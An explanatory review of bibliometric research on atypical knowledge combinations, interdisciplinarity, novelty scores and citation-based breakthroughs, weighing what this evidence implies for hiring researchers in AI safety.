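# Atypical combinations, interdisciplinary research and breakthroughs: the evidence and what it implies for hiring in AI safety

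## What these studies measure

Organisations that hire for AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, often ask whether a researcher who has worked in several fields is more likely to produce a breakthrough than one who knows a single field deeply. Most of the evidence comes from the science of science, the quantitative study of how scientists do research, which uses records of papers, patents, citations and careers. This research examines whether breakthroughs come from unusual combinations of knowledge, from small or large teams, and from work that crosses disciplines. Much of the difficulty in using the evidence is that the studies usually examine papers, whereas employers choose people. Loose use of words such as "novel" and "interdisciplinary" adds to the difficulty.

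### Papers, references and recombination

A typical database records each paper's title, year, journal, authors and references. Citation counts come from the reference lists. If paper B lists paper A among its references, A gains one citation. *SciSciNet* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2023) is an open database of more than 134 million publications, with links to funding and to public uses of the research.

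Some of these studies exclude types of publication that are important in AI. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) uses a citation network of 56 million journal articles and excludes references to conference papers and books, which make up about 10% of all references. That is a small loss for science as a whole, but conferences are a major channel for AI research. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) includes conference papers for that reason, but excludes preprints because databases often hold incomplete references for them. It acknowledges that a disproportionate share of AI work appears as preprints. A researcher whose best work came out as preprints would be hard to see in such data.

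Most of the measures rest on the idea that new knowledge recombines old knowledge. The economist Joseph Schumpeter described innovation in the 1930s as the making of "new combinations". *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) starts from a similar premise, that the building blocks of new ideas often lie in existing knowledge. On this view, a paper's reference list is a rough inventory of the pieces of knowledge it combines. Researchers disagree about what should count as a piece, and Ke and colleagues list journals, chemicals, keywords, concepts and topics among the choices.

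A paper's reference list shows which earlier work it combines, but not how it combines them. *New and atypical combinations* (Fontana, Iori and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with carbon, whose atoms form diamond or graphite depending on how they bond. Similarly, a routine exercise and a discovery could have identical reference lists.

### Novelty, interdisciplinarity, disruption and impact

In this literature, novelty is a property of a paper's inputs. It means how far the paper is from the combinations or ideas that existed when it came out. Many novelty scores are based on atypical combinations, which are pairs of sources (usually journals) that papers cite together less often than chance would predict. A researcher can compute such a score on the day of publication, before anyone has reacted to the paper.

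Interdisciplinarity is the span of fields that a piece of research draws on or joins. Researchers commonly score it by how many fields the reference list covers, how evenly the references are spread across them and how far apart the fields are. Interdisciplinary work isn't always novel. Biostatisticians, for example, routinely combine biology and statistics, and that combination is not new. The two are easy to confuse because a paper that reaches across distant fields will often contain unusual pairs. Discoveries can come from one field or from several. Fontana and colleagues give two Nobel Prizes in physics as examples: the 2007 prize, for giant magnetoresistance, went to work within a single area, while the laser spectroscopy behind the 2005 prize drew on materials science, chemistry, optoelectronics and atomic physics.

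The disruption index runs from −1 to +1 and is high when later papers cite a work without citing the sources it built on, which suggests that the work has replaced them. Impact is the number of citations, regardless of what else the citing papers cite. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) describes this as the difference between attention and redirection, since a paper can be widely read without changing its field's direction. A paper can also change its field's direction but reach few readers. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, describe a scheme with separate axes for citations and disruption that includes a category for such papers.

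A hypothetical paper shows how far the scores can diverge. In it, two authors apply auction theory to how bees choose flowers. Half of its references come from economic theory and half from pollination ecology. Ten years later, twelve papers have cited it, and ten of them also cite some of its references.

| Quantity | What researchers look at | When they can score it | The bee paper |
|---|---|---|---|
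| Novelty | Pairs of sources in the reference list | At publication | High: hardly anyone cites these journals together |
| Interdisciplinarity | Span of fields in the reference list | At publication | High: economics and ecology lie far apart |
| Disruption | Whether later papers also cite the paper's own sources | Years later | Just below zero |
| Impact | Number of later citations | Years later | Low |

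This paper would rank near the top for novelty but would not be counted among highly cited papers. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, give a real example of the opposite. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which laid the foundation for the modern computer, had seven references, all to mainstream mathematics and logic. By their reading, a score based on unusual journal pairs would rate it as conventional, even though Turing used these familiar sources in a new way.

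### Breadth in a paper, a team or a person

A paper is broad if its references span several fields, a team is broad if its members come from different fields, and a person is broad if their past work spans several fields. The US National Academies' 2005 definition of interdisciplinary research covers work "by teams or individuals", so readers can't tell from the word "interdisciplinary" alone which kind of breadth a study is about.

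A reference list that spans several fields doesn't show whether a team of specialists or a single generalist wrote the paper. Suppose a plant pathologist, a satellite engineer and a statistician, none of whom has ever published outside their own field, write a paper on spotting crop disease from space. Its references span three fields, but an employer who hired any one of the three researchers would get a specialist, someone whose past work lies in one narrow area. A generalist, whose own past work spans several areas, might have written a paper with the same references alone.

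Abramo, D'Angelo and Zhang (2018), in *A comparison of two approaches for measuring interdisciplinary research output*, call the mix of specialists in a team interpersonal diversity and the breadth of an individual intrapersonal diversity. They studied publications by Italian professors, each of whom must register in exactly one of 370 fields, so a measure that counts authors' fields can never classify a single-author paper as interdisciplinary. But the most diverse reference list among the 43,667 publications was in a physicist's single-author paper on random tessellations, which cited work from 31 subject categories. Some papers by authors from several fields cited work from only one category.

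A measure based on people's past papers comes closer to what an employer wants to know. *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications* (2025) profiles each author's earlier work across 19 broad topics and scores a team by how much its members' profiles differ. A lone author scores zero by definition, even one who has published on all 19 topics, and two generalists with identical profiles would also score zero. An employer can therefore infer from a high score that a team's members differ from one another, but very little about whether any of them is broad.

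### What stands for a breakthrough

The most common stand-in for a breakthrough is the hit paper, a paper in the top few per cent by citations, usually the top 5%, often among papers from the same field and year. Other researchers use prizes or expert-compiled lists. These standards can select very different numbers of papers. Fontana and colleagues found only 31 papers in the American Physical Society's journals linked to Nobel Prizes of the previous 50 years. A top-5% rule applied to their sample of 230,854 articles from those journals would yield about 11,500 hits. *Identifying potential breakthrough publications using refined citation analyses* (2015), which uses high citation counts to identify possible breakthroughs, acknowledges that the counts cannot separate greater breakthroughs from lesser ones.

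Prizes and expert lists come closer to the ordinary meaning of "breakthrough", but they provide small samples and involve some guesswork. A Nobel committee honours people for a discovery, so someone has to decide which papers contain it. The list behind *Measuring the Potential of Scientific Literature* (2025) includes papers that laureates cited in their Nobel lectures and certain papers from around the time of the prize-winning work. *Convergent validity of several indicators measuring disruptiveness with milestone assignments* (2020) uses milestone papers chosen by physicists. Both methods depend on reputation, so they favour work that has had time to become well known.

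Studies still usually use citations as the outcome because almost every paper has a citation count. *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?* (2022) sets out the argument that scientists cite to acknowledge influence, so a count reflects a paper's influence on later research. But scientists also cite to persuade, or because a method is convenient. A count may also miss rigour and originality, which are part of research quality along with significance.

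Thelwall and colleagues tested the proxy in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022) by comparing field-adjusted citations with UK quality assessments of 87,739 articles across 34 subject areas. The correlation was positive in every area but ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, and no field had a citation level above which every article was excellent. Citations therefore seem good enough for comparing very large groups of papers, but they are weak evidence for judging a single paper and even weaker evidence for judging a person with five papers.

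Researchers must also choose a citation window, the number of years after publication during which they count citations. A longer window captures more of the work that the field recognises late, but it excludes more recent papers. For *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024), the researchers counted citations over ten years and so had to remove everything from 2013 to 2021. Ding and colleagues use both three-year and ten-year windows. Even a short window can run past the end of the data, a limit that *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) notes for its papers from 2022 to 2024. In 2026, requiring a full ten-year window excludes papers published after about 2016, and therefore nearly all the research on today's AI systems.

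### From papers to hires

Even if papers with broad reference lists become hits more often than narrow ones, that would not show that hiring a broad researcher raises an organisation's chance of a hit. Ability and funding may produce both the breadth and the citations, by giving some scientists more freedom to work across fields. Larger teams may bring more varied references and also more colleagues who will later cite the work. Most failed projects produce no paper, so if cross-field projects fail more often, the published ones will look better than the average attempt. Studies of careers can also leave out failures. *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* sampled only authors with more than 30 papers and careers of over 20 years, which excludes everyone who quit early.

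Nearly all the evidence is observational, meaning that researchers studied what scientists chose to do rather than assigning them to do it. Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2022), in *Twin Papers*, describe most work on the causes of citations as observational and mention one exception, a randomised trial on open access. Klebel and Traag, in *Introduction to causality in science studies*, warn that many publications in the field lack the methods to support their causal claims, and that mistaking a predictive pattern for a cause can make policy advice useless or harmful.

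If broad researchers tend to be able, breadth could be a useful sign of ability even if it has no effect on their work. But the employer has already read the candidate's papers and perhaps set a work test, so breadth helps only if it improves on predictions made from those. A correlation across papers does not show whether it does.

Author fixed effects, a statistical method that compares papers by the same person, deal with part of the problem. Imagine that Ana writes eight broad papers, which average 30 citations, and two narrow ones, which average 28. Ben writes two broad papers, which average 12, and eight narrow ones, which average 10. Together, their broad papers average 26.4 citations and their narrow ones 13.6, so breadth appears to add almost 13 citations. Within each person's work, the difference is only two. The rest of the gap arises because Ana, whose papers of both kinds are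 cited more than Ben's, wrote most of the broad ones.

The method removes stable differences between people, such as early training, but not things that change during a career, such as a new grant or collaborator that arrives just as the work becomes broader. It also fits the hiring question imperfectly, because an employer choosing between Ana and Ben needs to consider the lasting differences between them, which the method removes. Its estimates are better evidence about which paper Ana should write next than about whether to hire her.

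## Unusual pairs of sources and highly cited papers

The best-known evidence linking unusual combinations to breakthroughs comes from *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, in which Brian Uzzi, Satyam Mukherjee, Michael Stringer and Ben Jones analysed 17.9 million research articles published between 1950 and 2000. They found that articles citing mostly familiar combinations of sources, along with a few unusual ones, became highly cited at nearly twice the normal rate. A familiar core was associated with a larger gain than unusual pairings were, so the findings support a narrower claim than that unusual combinations in general lead to breakthroughs.

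### How the score works

The method uses papers' reference lists to measure how often scientists cite two journals together. The researchers' example is a 1980 chemistry paper, "Synthesis of the 5 Natural Cannabis Spirans", which cites eleven papers and a thesis. The thesis is excluded because the data come from the Web of Science, which mainly indexes journal articles. The eleven papers form 55 pairs, and the method replaces each paper with the journal that published it. Three appeared in *Tetrahedron* and two in *Experientia*, so this reference list adds six to the count for that pair of journals. The researchers did the same for every article published in 1980 to get the observed frequency of each journal pair that year.

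Raw counts can mislead, because two heavily cited journals will often appear together by accident. The researchers therefore built ten artificial versions of the whole citation network by shuffling its links at random. A link could swap only with another link that had the same citing year and the same cited year. Each paper kept its number of references, its number of citations and the years in which those citations arrived, but lost any tendency to cite its own field. The average count for a journal pair across the ten versions is its expected frequency. The pair's score is then

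z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation describes how much the count varies across the ten shuffles. If z is above zero, scientists cite the two journals together more often than chance would produce, and the pair counts as conventional. If z is below zero, the pair counts as atypical.

In 1980, *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia* were cited together 454 times, compared with 256 expected by chance, giving a z-score of 21.55. *Tetrahedron* and *Life Sciences* had a z-score of −17.67, meaning they were cited together less often than expected. A pair can be atypical even if it appears often. The *Journal of the American Chemical Society* and *Life Sciences* were cited together 469 times, slightly more than *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia*, but both are cited so often that 3,147 times would be expected by chance.

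Every paper therefore has a z-score for each pair in its reference list, and the researchers summarized these scores by their median and 10th percentile. The median describes the bulk of the paper's combinations, and the 10th percentile, below which the lowest tenth of the scores fall, describes its most unusual ones. A paper has an unusual tail if its 10th-percentile score is below zero, and a conventional core if its median is in the upper half of all papers' medians.

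The threshold for a conventional core is very high. Half of the papers from the 1990s had a median above 99.5, and only 2.67% had a median below zero. Most papers in the less conventional half therefore still cite journals that are cited together far more often than chance would predict.

By contrast, a paper needs only a few references from a distant field to have an unusual tail. Suppose that a paper has 20 references, which form 190 pairs, and that every pair across two distant fields scores below zero while every pair within a field scores far above it. If 18 references come from economics and two from ecology, 36 of the pairs (19%) cross fields, so the 10th percentile is below zero while the median stays high. If the hypothetical paper on auction theory and bees had ten references from each field, 100 of the 190 pairs would cross fields, so even the median would be below zero and the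 paper would have no conventional core.

A specialist's paper with a couple of references from elsewhere can therefore have the mix that Uzzi and colleagues associate with the most hits. A paper split evenly between two distant fields would not have that mix. This matters for hiring because a specialist could find two outside references by reading a little more widely or asking a colleague.

### What the hit rates show

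The main comparison covers papers published from 1990 to 2000 and defines a hit as a paper in the top 5% of the whole dataset by citations over eight years. *A New Method for Identifying Recombinations of Existing Knowledge*, a 2015 follow-up by Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues, named the four possible groups of papers, and the table includes those names.

| Type of paper | Name | Share of papers | Hit rate | Share of all hits |
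|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional core and unusual tail | Darwin's Tower | 6.7% | 9.11% | 12% |
| Conventional core only | Accepted Wisdom | 44% | 5.82% | 51% |
| Unusual tail only | Avant-garde | 26% | 5.33% | 28% |
| Neither | Platypus | 23% | 2.05% | 9% |

The original paper's chart of group sizes identifies the groups only by bar colour. The supplement uses green for papers with both features, red for those with only an unusual tail and orange (gold in the chart's caption) for those with neither, which leaves blue for those with only a conventional core. Two checks support this reading. The two groups with a conventional core make up 50.7% of papers, and the definition requires about half. The four hit rates, weighted by group size, average 5.03%, close to the 5% set by the definition of a hit. The last column of the table also comes from multiplying each group's size by its hit rate.

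"Nearly twice" compares the 9.11% for papers with both features to the 5% base rate. To see what goes with an unusual tail alone, one has to pool the two groups that have such a tail and compare them with the two that do not:

- With an unusual tail: (6.7 × 9.11 + 26 × 5.33) / 32.7 = 6.10%
- Without one: (44 × 5.82 + 23 × 2.05) / 67 = 4.53%

Papers with unusual tails therefore became hits about 1.35 times as often as papers without them. If the shares of 23% and 26% were swapped, the ratio would be 1.40. The same calculation for a conventional core gives hit rates of 6.25% with one and 3.79% without, a ratio of 1.65. A conventional core is thus associated with a bigger difference in hit rate than an unusual tail is.

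These ratios are approximate. The caption's shares imply that about 33% of papers had an unusual tail, but the paper's text gives 40.7% for the 1990s, so the two figures may cover somewhat different sets of papers.

The ratio of 1.35 also reflects the fact that about four fifths of the papers with an unusual tail lack a conventional core, which lowers their average hit rate. Among papers with a conventional core, those with an unusual tail became hits 1.57 times as often as those without (9.11% against 5.82%). Among papers without a conventional core, the ratio was 2.6. The 1.35 is the appropriate ratio for someone who knows only that a paper contains unusual pairs. The 1.57 is more relevant to an author deciding whether to add an unusual element to otherwise mainstream work, but it would predict the result only if the unusual element caused the citations.

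Papers with both a conventional core and an unusual tail had the highest hit rate, but they were a small group and made up only about 12% of hits. About half of all hits had a conventional core and no unusual tail, and some 60% had no unusual tail, whatever their core. A funder who supported only papers with both features would have missed most of the decade's highly cited work, and more than 90% of the papers it supported would not have been hits.

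Uzzi and colleagues divided papers into eleven bands of conventionality, measured by median z-score, and into three groups by number of authors. They ran a separate regression for each of the 33 cells, adjusting for field. Papers with unusual tails were more often hits at every level of conventionality. The hit rate rose with conventionality until the 85th to 95th percentile and then fell.

One possible reason, which the researchers raise, is that working in the mainstream of a research area helps, since other scientists are currently looking there. A very familiar core may mean only that many people are working on the topic and could cite the paper. If so, some of the advantage comes from the size of the audience and is weak evidence of the idea's quality.

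Uzzi and colleagues use Newton and Darwin to illustrate how scientists deliberately make their work look conventional. Newton set out his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry, although he had used his new calculus to develop them, and Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with the selective breeding of dogs, cattle and birds. These cases raise a problem for the measure, because a reference list may reflect how an author introduced an idea to readers more than how the author arrived at it.

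The pattern appeared in each decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, and with hits defined as either the top 1% or the top 10% of papers by citations. It also held when the researchers defined the tail by the 1st, 5th or 20th percentile, but the link between unusual pairs and hits disappeared beyond the 30th percentile. The evidence therefore favours a small share of unusual pairs, and does not support the idea that more is always better.

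### Teams and unusual tails

Papers with more authors were more likely to contain unusual pairs. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, 36.1% of papers by one author had an unusual tail, compared with 39.8% of papers by two authors and 49.7% of papers by three or more. The medians did not differ significantly by number of authors, so larger teams added unusual pairs without giving up a familiar core. The paper suggests that teams help scientists cope with the growing knowledge each field demands, by combining depth in one area with access to others.

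These percentages don't show whether the unusual references came from several specialists or from one team member with broad knowledge. They also combine all fields, although fields differ in typical team size and in how often their papers contain unusual pairs.

Teams had more hits than solo authors at almost every mix of conventional and unusual sources. In an example from Mukherjee and colleagues, a team's paper had nearly twice the chance of becoming a hit as a single author's, though both were at the 90th percentile of conventionality and had unusual tails. Their similar reference profiles cannot explain this difference. Teams may do better work with the same sources, as the researchers believe, or they may have more resources and more colleagues who will cite them.

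The finding about teams also depends on the measure of novelty. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Novelty Measurement Indicator of Academic Papers*, scored 20,184 papers by how rarely their references cite one another. Their formula is 1 minus the cube root of the share of reference pairs with a citation between them, so a paper scores 1 if none of its references cites any other. By this measure, papers by larger teams were very slightly less novel (correlation −0.023). The sample was unusual because it consisted of papers in *Science* and *Nature*, papers in the top 1% by citations, and papers that nobody had cited.

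The uncited papers in that sample had the highest average novelty and the papers in *Science* and *Nature* the lowest. Liang and colleagues see this partly as a sign that very novel work takes time to win recognition. The scoring method and the mix of fields could also contribute. A paper with only two references, neither of which cites the other, automatically receives the maximum score, however ordinary its content. Social science papers, which score higher than others on this measure, made up about 43% of the uncited group but only 4% of the *Science* and *Nature* group, which could explain much of the gap.

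### Crossing fields and making unusual pairs

In the 1990s, only 40.1% of journal pairs from different disciplines were unusual. Uzzi and colleagues classified pairs by whether the two journals shared one of the Web of Science's 243 subject categories. Pairs within a category were conventional over 90% of the time, with average z-scores of around 65. Pairs across categories had average z-scores of around 5, and most were above zero.

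*Human Genetics* and *Nucleic Acids Research*, for example, belong to different categories but have a z-score of 3,386, because people who study genes routinely need both. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *Brain Research*, also in different categories, have a z-score of −121.

Unusual pairs also occur within disciplines: 8 to 9% of the pairs within a single category were atypical. A researcher can therefore make unusual combinations without leaving a discipline, and someone who works across disciplines for a whole career may never make one. Evidence about hits among papers with unusual pairs is thus not evidence about interdisciplinary papers or the people who write them, and an employer can't tell from a candidate's interdisciplinary background whether the candidate makes unusual combinations.

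### Differences between fields and journals

The expected counts come from a shuffled network in which papers swap references regardless of subject. A history paper in this network is as likely to cite a chemistry journal as a chemistry paper is, if both were published in the same year and have the same number and ages of references. Compared with that baseline, nearly all normal science looks extremely conventional. The z-score also varies systematically by field, depending on how tightly each field's journals cite one another and how the database divides the field into journals.

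This creates a risk of confounding, where a third factor produces the link between two others. The headline comparison counts a paper as a hit if it is in the top 5% of the whole dataset, but papers in fields with long reference lists collect more citations than papers in mathematics, whatever their quality. If highly cited fields also have more papers with both a conventional core and an unusual tail, that mix will seem to produce hits even if it makes no difference within any field. Boyack and Klavans raised this concern about disciplines and journals in 2014, after repeating the analysis with another database, Scopus.

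The supplement to *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* redefines hits as the top 5% within each of the 243 subfields and ranks the four groups of papers in each. Papers with both features came first in 64.4% of subfields and first or second in 86.3%, so differences between fields cannot account for the whole pattern. But in 10.1% of subfields, or about 25 of them, papers with both features had the lowest hit rate of the four groups. In another 20.3%, the group with an unusual tail and no conventional core came first. Mukherjee and colleagues add that the main pattern holds in the fields with the most scientists, which suggests that many of the exceptions are small fields with noisier results.

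The AI safety literature is young and spans computer science, philosophy and policy, so we don't know where it would fall in this ranking. An average across 243 subfields of twentieth-century science is a weak guide to this field.

Adjusting for fields does not account for differences between journals. The method treats each journal as one body of knowledge. This works poorly for journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, which publish across many fields. A geneticist who cites a genetics paper in *Nature* alongside one in a specialist journal has combined two pieces of genetics, but the score depends on how often all scientists pair those two journals. Leading general journals also publish a large share of the best-known results. Papers that build on those results may be cited more because their topic is prominent, and their references to general journals could also affect their z-scores.

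Z-scores also move away from zero as the literature grows, even if scientists combine ideas as before, which matters for comparisons over time. If the literature doubled and citation habits stayed the same, the observed and expected counts for each pair would both double, but the standard deviation would grow only by a factor of about 1.4, as random variation in counts normally does. Every z-score would therefore keep its sign but be about 1.4 times as far from zero.

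The typical paper's median z-score rose from 69.0 in the 1980s to 99.5 in the 1990s. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude from rising z-scores that science is becoming steadily more conventional, but growth in the literature could account for some or all of the increase. The share of papers with an unusual tail, which depends only on the signs of z-scores and not their size, hardly changed between the two decades, from 40.8% to 40.7%. In management research, that share fell more clearly, from 19.6% in the 1970s to 16.8% in the 1990s.

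The same follow-up tracked the unusual pairs in hit papers from 1980. Twenty years later, those pairs were still unusual on average, but they varied more in how unusual they were, because some had become standard combinations while others remained rare. The researchers think nobody could have known at the time which would catch on. The follow-up covered only pairs in hit papers, so it does not show whether hit papers make their combinations catch on more often than other papers do.

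### Replication with newer data

Ke and colleagues repeated the calculation on almost 38 million papers from the Microsoft Academic Graph, an open database, and extended it to papers published up to 2019. For the 1990s, the four groups were nearly the same sizes as in the original study, and papers with a conventional core and an unusual tail again had the highest hit rate. That rate was 7.85%, about 1.6 times the 5% base rate, compared with 9.11%, about 1.8 times the base rate, in the original. The researchers suggest that the larger sample may have changed which papers count as hits.

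The advantage has also shrunk over time. In the new data, the hit rate for this group fell from 9.08% in the 1960s to 7.37% in the 2000s, just under one and a half times the base rate. Ke and colleagues suggest this may be because citations increasingly go to work connected with an established canon. They left out the 2010s because those papers had not had eight years to collect citations, so the comparison ends before modern deep learning began.

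This is a good replication in that a different team, using different data and its own code, found the same ordering, which shows that the result does not depend on the Web of Science. But the team copied the method closely, including its use of journals and its definition of a hit, so it would also have copied any flaw in the method. The replication also does not rule out confounding. Neither study compared papers by the same author, so differences in ability or funding could still explain some of the link.

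### Whether the score measures novelty

Even a perfectly stable link between the z-score and citations would be of limited interest if the score did not measure novelty. Researchers have tested whether it does by comparing scores with expert opinions. In *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019) studied 23,206 papers published between 2013 and 2015, using F1000Prime, a service on which biomedical experts recommended papers and tagged them with labels such as "new finding" or "confirmation".

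Instead of the original z-score, they tested a simpler version by Lee, Walsh and Wang, which divides the observed frequency of a journal pair by the frequency expected from how often each journal appears. This version doesn't require shuffled networks. Like the original, it takes the 10th percentile of a paper's pairs, so it measures only the tail of unusual pairs, not the conventional core.

When the tail score rose by one standard deviation, the expected number of "new finding" tags rose by 7.5%, "hypothesis" tags by 17.7%, "technical advance" tags by 28.8% and "novel drug target" tags by 58.8%. Tags for confirming earlier results fell by 13.5%. Scores based on first-time journal pairs or new keywords did worse, so Bornmann and colleagues recommended the tail score for measuring novelty.

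The effects are small, though. The average paper had 0.85 "new finding" tags, so a rise of 7.5% means about 0.06 of a tag. The pseudo R², which measures how well the model fits, was 0.33% for "new finding" and no higher than 2.84% for any tag. Such a score can show a difference between two groups of thousands of papers, but it is little help in judging whether a particular paper is novel, and it would be almost useless for comparing two job candidates.

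Papers with higher novelty scores received about 10% fewer "controversial" tags, which experts used for papers that challenge established dogma. The researchers had made no firm prediction about this tag, but the result suggests that the score detects new techniques and drug targets better than it detects work that overturns what a field believes.

Later authors have sometimes dropped these qualifications. *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) says that peer evaluations agreed with the measure of Uzzi and colleagues, but the test used the revised version of that measure.

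In a more recent paper, *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the original z-score with their own measure, based on medical subject headings, the standard terms with which the US National Library of Medicine indexes papers. Their measure counts a paper as novel if its terms rarely occur together, differ in meaning and sit far apart in the library's hierarchy of terms. For articles from the journal *PLoS ONE*, it agreed better than the z-score did with expert tags from H1 Connect, the successor to F1000Prime. The result deserves some caution, since the researchers were testing their own measure on 1,837 recommended papers from one journal. But it fits a criticism they repeat from earlier work, that scores based on references may capture interdisciplinarity instead of novelty.

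Expert opinion is an imperfect standard. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be influenced by knowing a paper's citation count, in which case their tags mix novelty with impact. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) makes a similar point about reviewers' novelty ratings at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Good papers also tend to be novel, so a metric can agree with reviewers by detecting quality rather than novelty. One system based on a language model did well on the reviewers' ratings but failed to detect when the earlier work used for comparison included an exact copy of the paper being assessed.

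Using journals as the units of knowledge also leaves out a lot. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) distinguishes papers that cite unusual pairs of journals from papers that connect two concepts for the first time, and notes that a paper can do either without the other.

Interviews give another reason for doubt. Bornmann and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Tahamtan and Bornmann asked researchers who had written landmark papers in bibliometrics where their ideas had come from. The researchers mentioned practical problems, conversations with colleagues and exchange with other disciplines. They had used the cited literature mostly to place their ideas in the field. The group was small and came from one specialty, but if their experience is common, some of the most important combinations of knowledge never appear in a reference list.

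Researchers still use the score to measure novelty. In *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to 273,109 publications from 76 large facilities such as synchrotrons. They found that teams cited more unusual pairs of journals when visiting scientists shared the leadership of a project with the facility's own staff. They interpret this as higher novelty and draw lessons from it for how facilities should organise collaboration.

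## Why new combinations are riskier and recognised later

A pair of journals can be atypical without being new, because scientists may already have cited them together hundreds of times. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, applied a stricter test by looking for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Papers with many such pairs were cited more on average than other papers, but their citation counts varied more and took longer to grow.

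### Scoring first-time pairs

The study covers 661,643 research articles from 2001. For each one, the researchers listed every pair of journals in the references and kept the pairs that no paper since 1980 had cited together. They then weighted each new pair by the distance between the two journals, which they judged by the company each journal keeps. If scientists often cite both journals alongside the same third journals, the two are close. Cosine similarity measures this overlap, from 0 for journals with no companions in common to 1 for journals with matching profiles. A paper's score is

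novelty = sum of (1 − cosine similarity) over all its new pairs

so a paper without new pairs scores zero.

One example is a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann on a microscope that slices tissue as it images it, a method that later helped efforts to map the brain's wiring. The paper cited 19 journals, which form 171 pairs, and nine of those pairs were new. One joined *Nature Materials* with *Current Opinion in Neurobiology*. Papers often cited each of these journals alongside *Science*, so their similarity was 0.31 and the pair added 0.69 (1 minus 0.31) to the paper's novelty score. The total of 5.79 put the paper in the top 1% of its field for novelty. All nine new pairs involved *Nature Materials*, so the paper would have scored zero without that journal.

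To remove trivial combinations, the method ignores the least cited half of journals and counts a new pair only if another paper uses it within the next three years. Because of the second filter, nobody can compute the score at publication, and the score could favour papers that attracted followers. The results held when the researchers dropped both filters.

By this measure, 88.6% of papers had no new pairs. Another 10.5% were moderately novel, usually with one new pair, and 1% were highly novel, meaning they scored in the top 1% of their subject category. These shares count a paper once for each of its subject categories. Highly novel papers typically had seven new pairs. About 96% of new pairs crossed disciplines, but fewer than 8% of cross-disciplinary pairs were new. An interdisciplinary background is therefore a poor sign that someone makes new combinations, just as it is a poor sign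 that they make unusual ones.

### Higher average citations and a wider spread

The table compares novel papers with papers that had no new pairs. The estimates adjust for field, number of references, number of authors and international collaboration. They use citations over 15 years unless the row gives another window.

| Outcome | Moderately novel | Highly novel |
|---|---|---|
| Average citations | +3% | +16% |
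| Dispersion of citations | No clear difference | +18% |
| Odds of being in the least cited 10%, against the middle 80% | −5% | +15% |
| Odds of being in the top 10%, against the middle 80% | +6% | +18% |
| Odds of being in the top 1% after 1 year | −24% | −27% |
| Odds of being in the top 1% after 3 years | −10% | No clear difference |
| Odds of being in the top 1% after 15 years | +13% | +57% |
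| Odds of being in the top 1% by home-field citations | −10% | No clear difference |
| Odds of being in the top 1% by foreign-field citations | +37% | +95% |
| Journal impact factor | −10% | −17% |

Highly novel papers were more likely than others to do very well or very badly. The researchers modelled the variance of a paper's citations as μ + αμ², where μ is the expected number of citations and α is the dispersion. Both are higher for highly novel papers. Their expected citations are 16% higher, while the standard deviation is about 25% higher for a paper with a fair number of citations. Moderately novel papers showed no such extra risk.

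The 57% is much smaller than the raw difference. Before any adjustment, 3.14% of highly novel papers reached the top 1%, about 3.5 times the 0.90% of papers without new pairs. Much of that gap probably arises because papers with longer reference lists have more chances to include a new pair and also tend to be cited more. Even in the raw figures, about 97 of every 100 highly novel papers missed the top 1%.

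Wang and colleagues also put their score and a version of the atypicality score from the previous section into the same regressions. Atypical pairs were more strongly linked to top-1% papers in the long run, and first-time pairs to a wide spread of outcomes. The extra risk therefore seems to apply mainly to first-time combinations. It also appeared mainly in the natural sciences and engineering, a group that included computer science. The researchers did not find it reliably in the social sciences or humanities, which their database covers less well.

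This evidence covers only published papers, which leave out most failed projects, so the true risk of trying something new could be higher.

### How long recognition takes

One or two years after publication, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be in the top 1%. They had caught up by the third year, were ahead from the fourth, and kept extending their lead until the fifteenth. Moderately novel papers stayed behind through the fourth year and were not clearly ahead until the ninth. The microscope paper from 2004 did not enter the top 1% in biology until 2012.

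This can affect a ranking. In an invented example, five papers appear in the same field and year, and two are highly novel.

| Paper | Citations after 3 years | Rank | Citations after 15 years | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, conventional | 30 | 1 | 70 | 2 |
| B, conventional | 22 | 2 | 48 | 3 |
| C, conventional | 14 | 3 | 30 | 4 |
| D, highly novel | 9 | 4 | 120 | 1 |
| E, highly novel | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

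A committee that rewarded the top three papers after three years would have missed D, which eventually became the most cited. But waiting for novel work to be recognised would not have helped the author of E, and after three years the committee would have had little basis for telling D from E. The example exaggerates the real differences, which are averages over hundreds of thousands of papers.

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Delayed Recognition of Novel Ideas*, found a similar delay in a study of 733,648 physics papers, using atypical journal pairs to measure novelty. They measured delay by how far a paper's yearly citations stay below a straight line drawn from its publication year to its most-cited year. About 59% of the papers with long delays were novel, compared with 38% of those that were recognised at once.

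Tao and colleagues also found that moderately novel papers were more likely to reach high impact than the most radical ones. Wang and colleagues, who looked at first-time pairs, found that the most novel papers were more likely to do so, and their advantage grew when "highly novel" was restricted to the top 0.1%. The two studies used different measures and covered different fields, and Tao and colleagues used a model to predict each paper's lifetime citations. It is therefore unsettled whether the most radical combinations do best.

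The delay matters most when hiring early-career candidates, whose papers are mostly a few years old. Low citation counts at that age are only weak evidence against an unconventional paper, but they aren't evidence in its favour, since most papers with few early citations never become well known.

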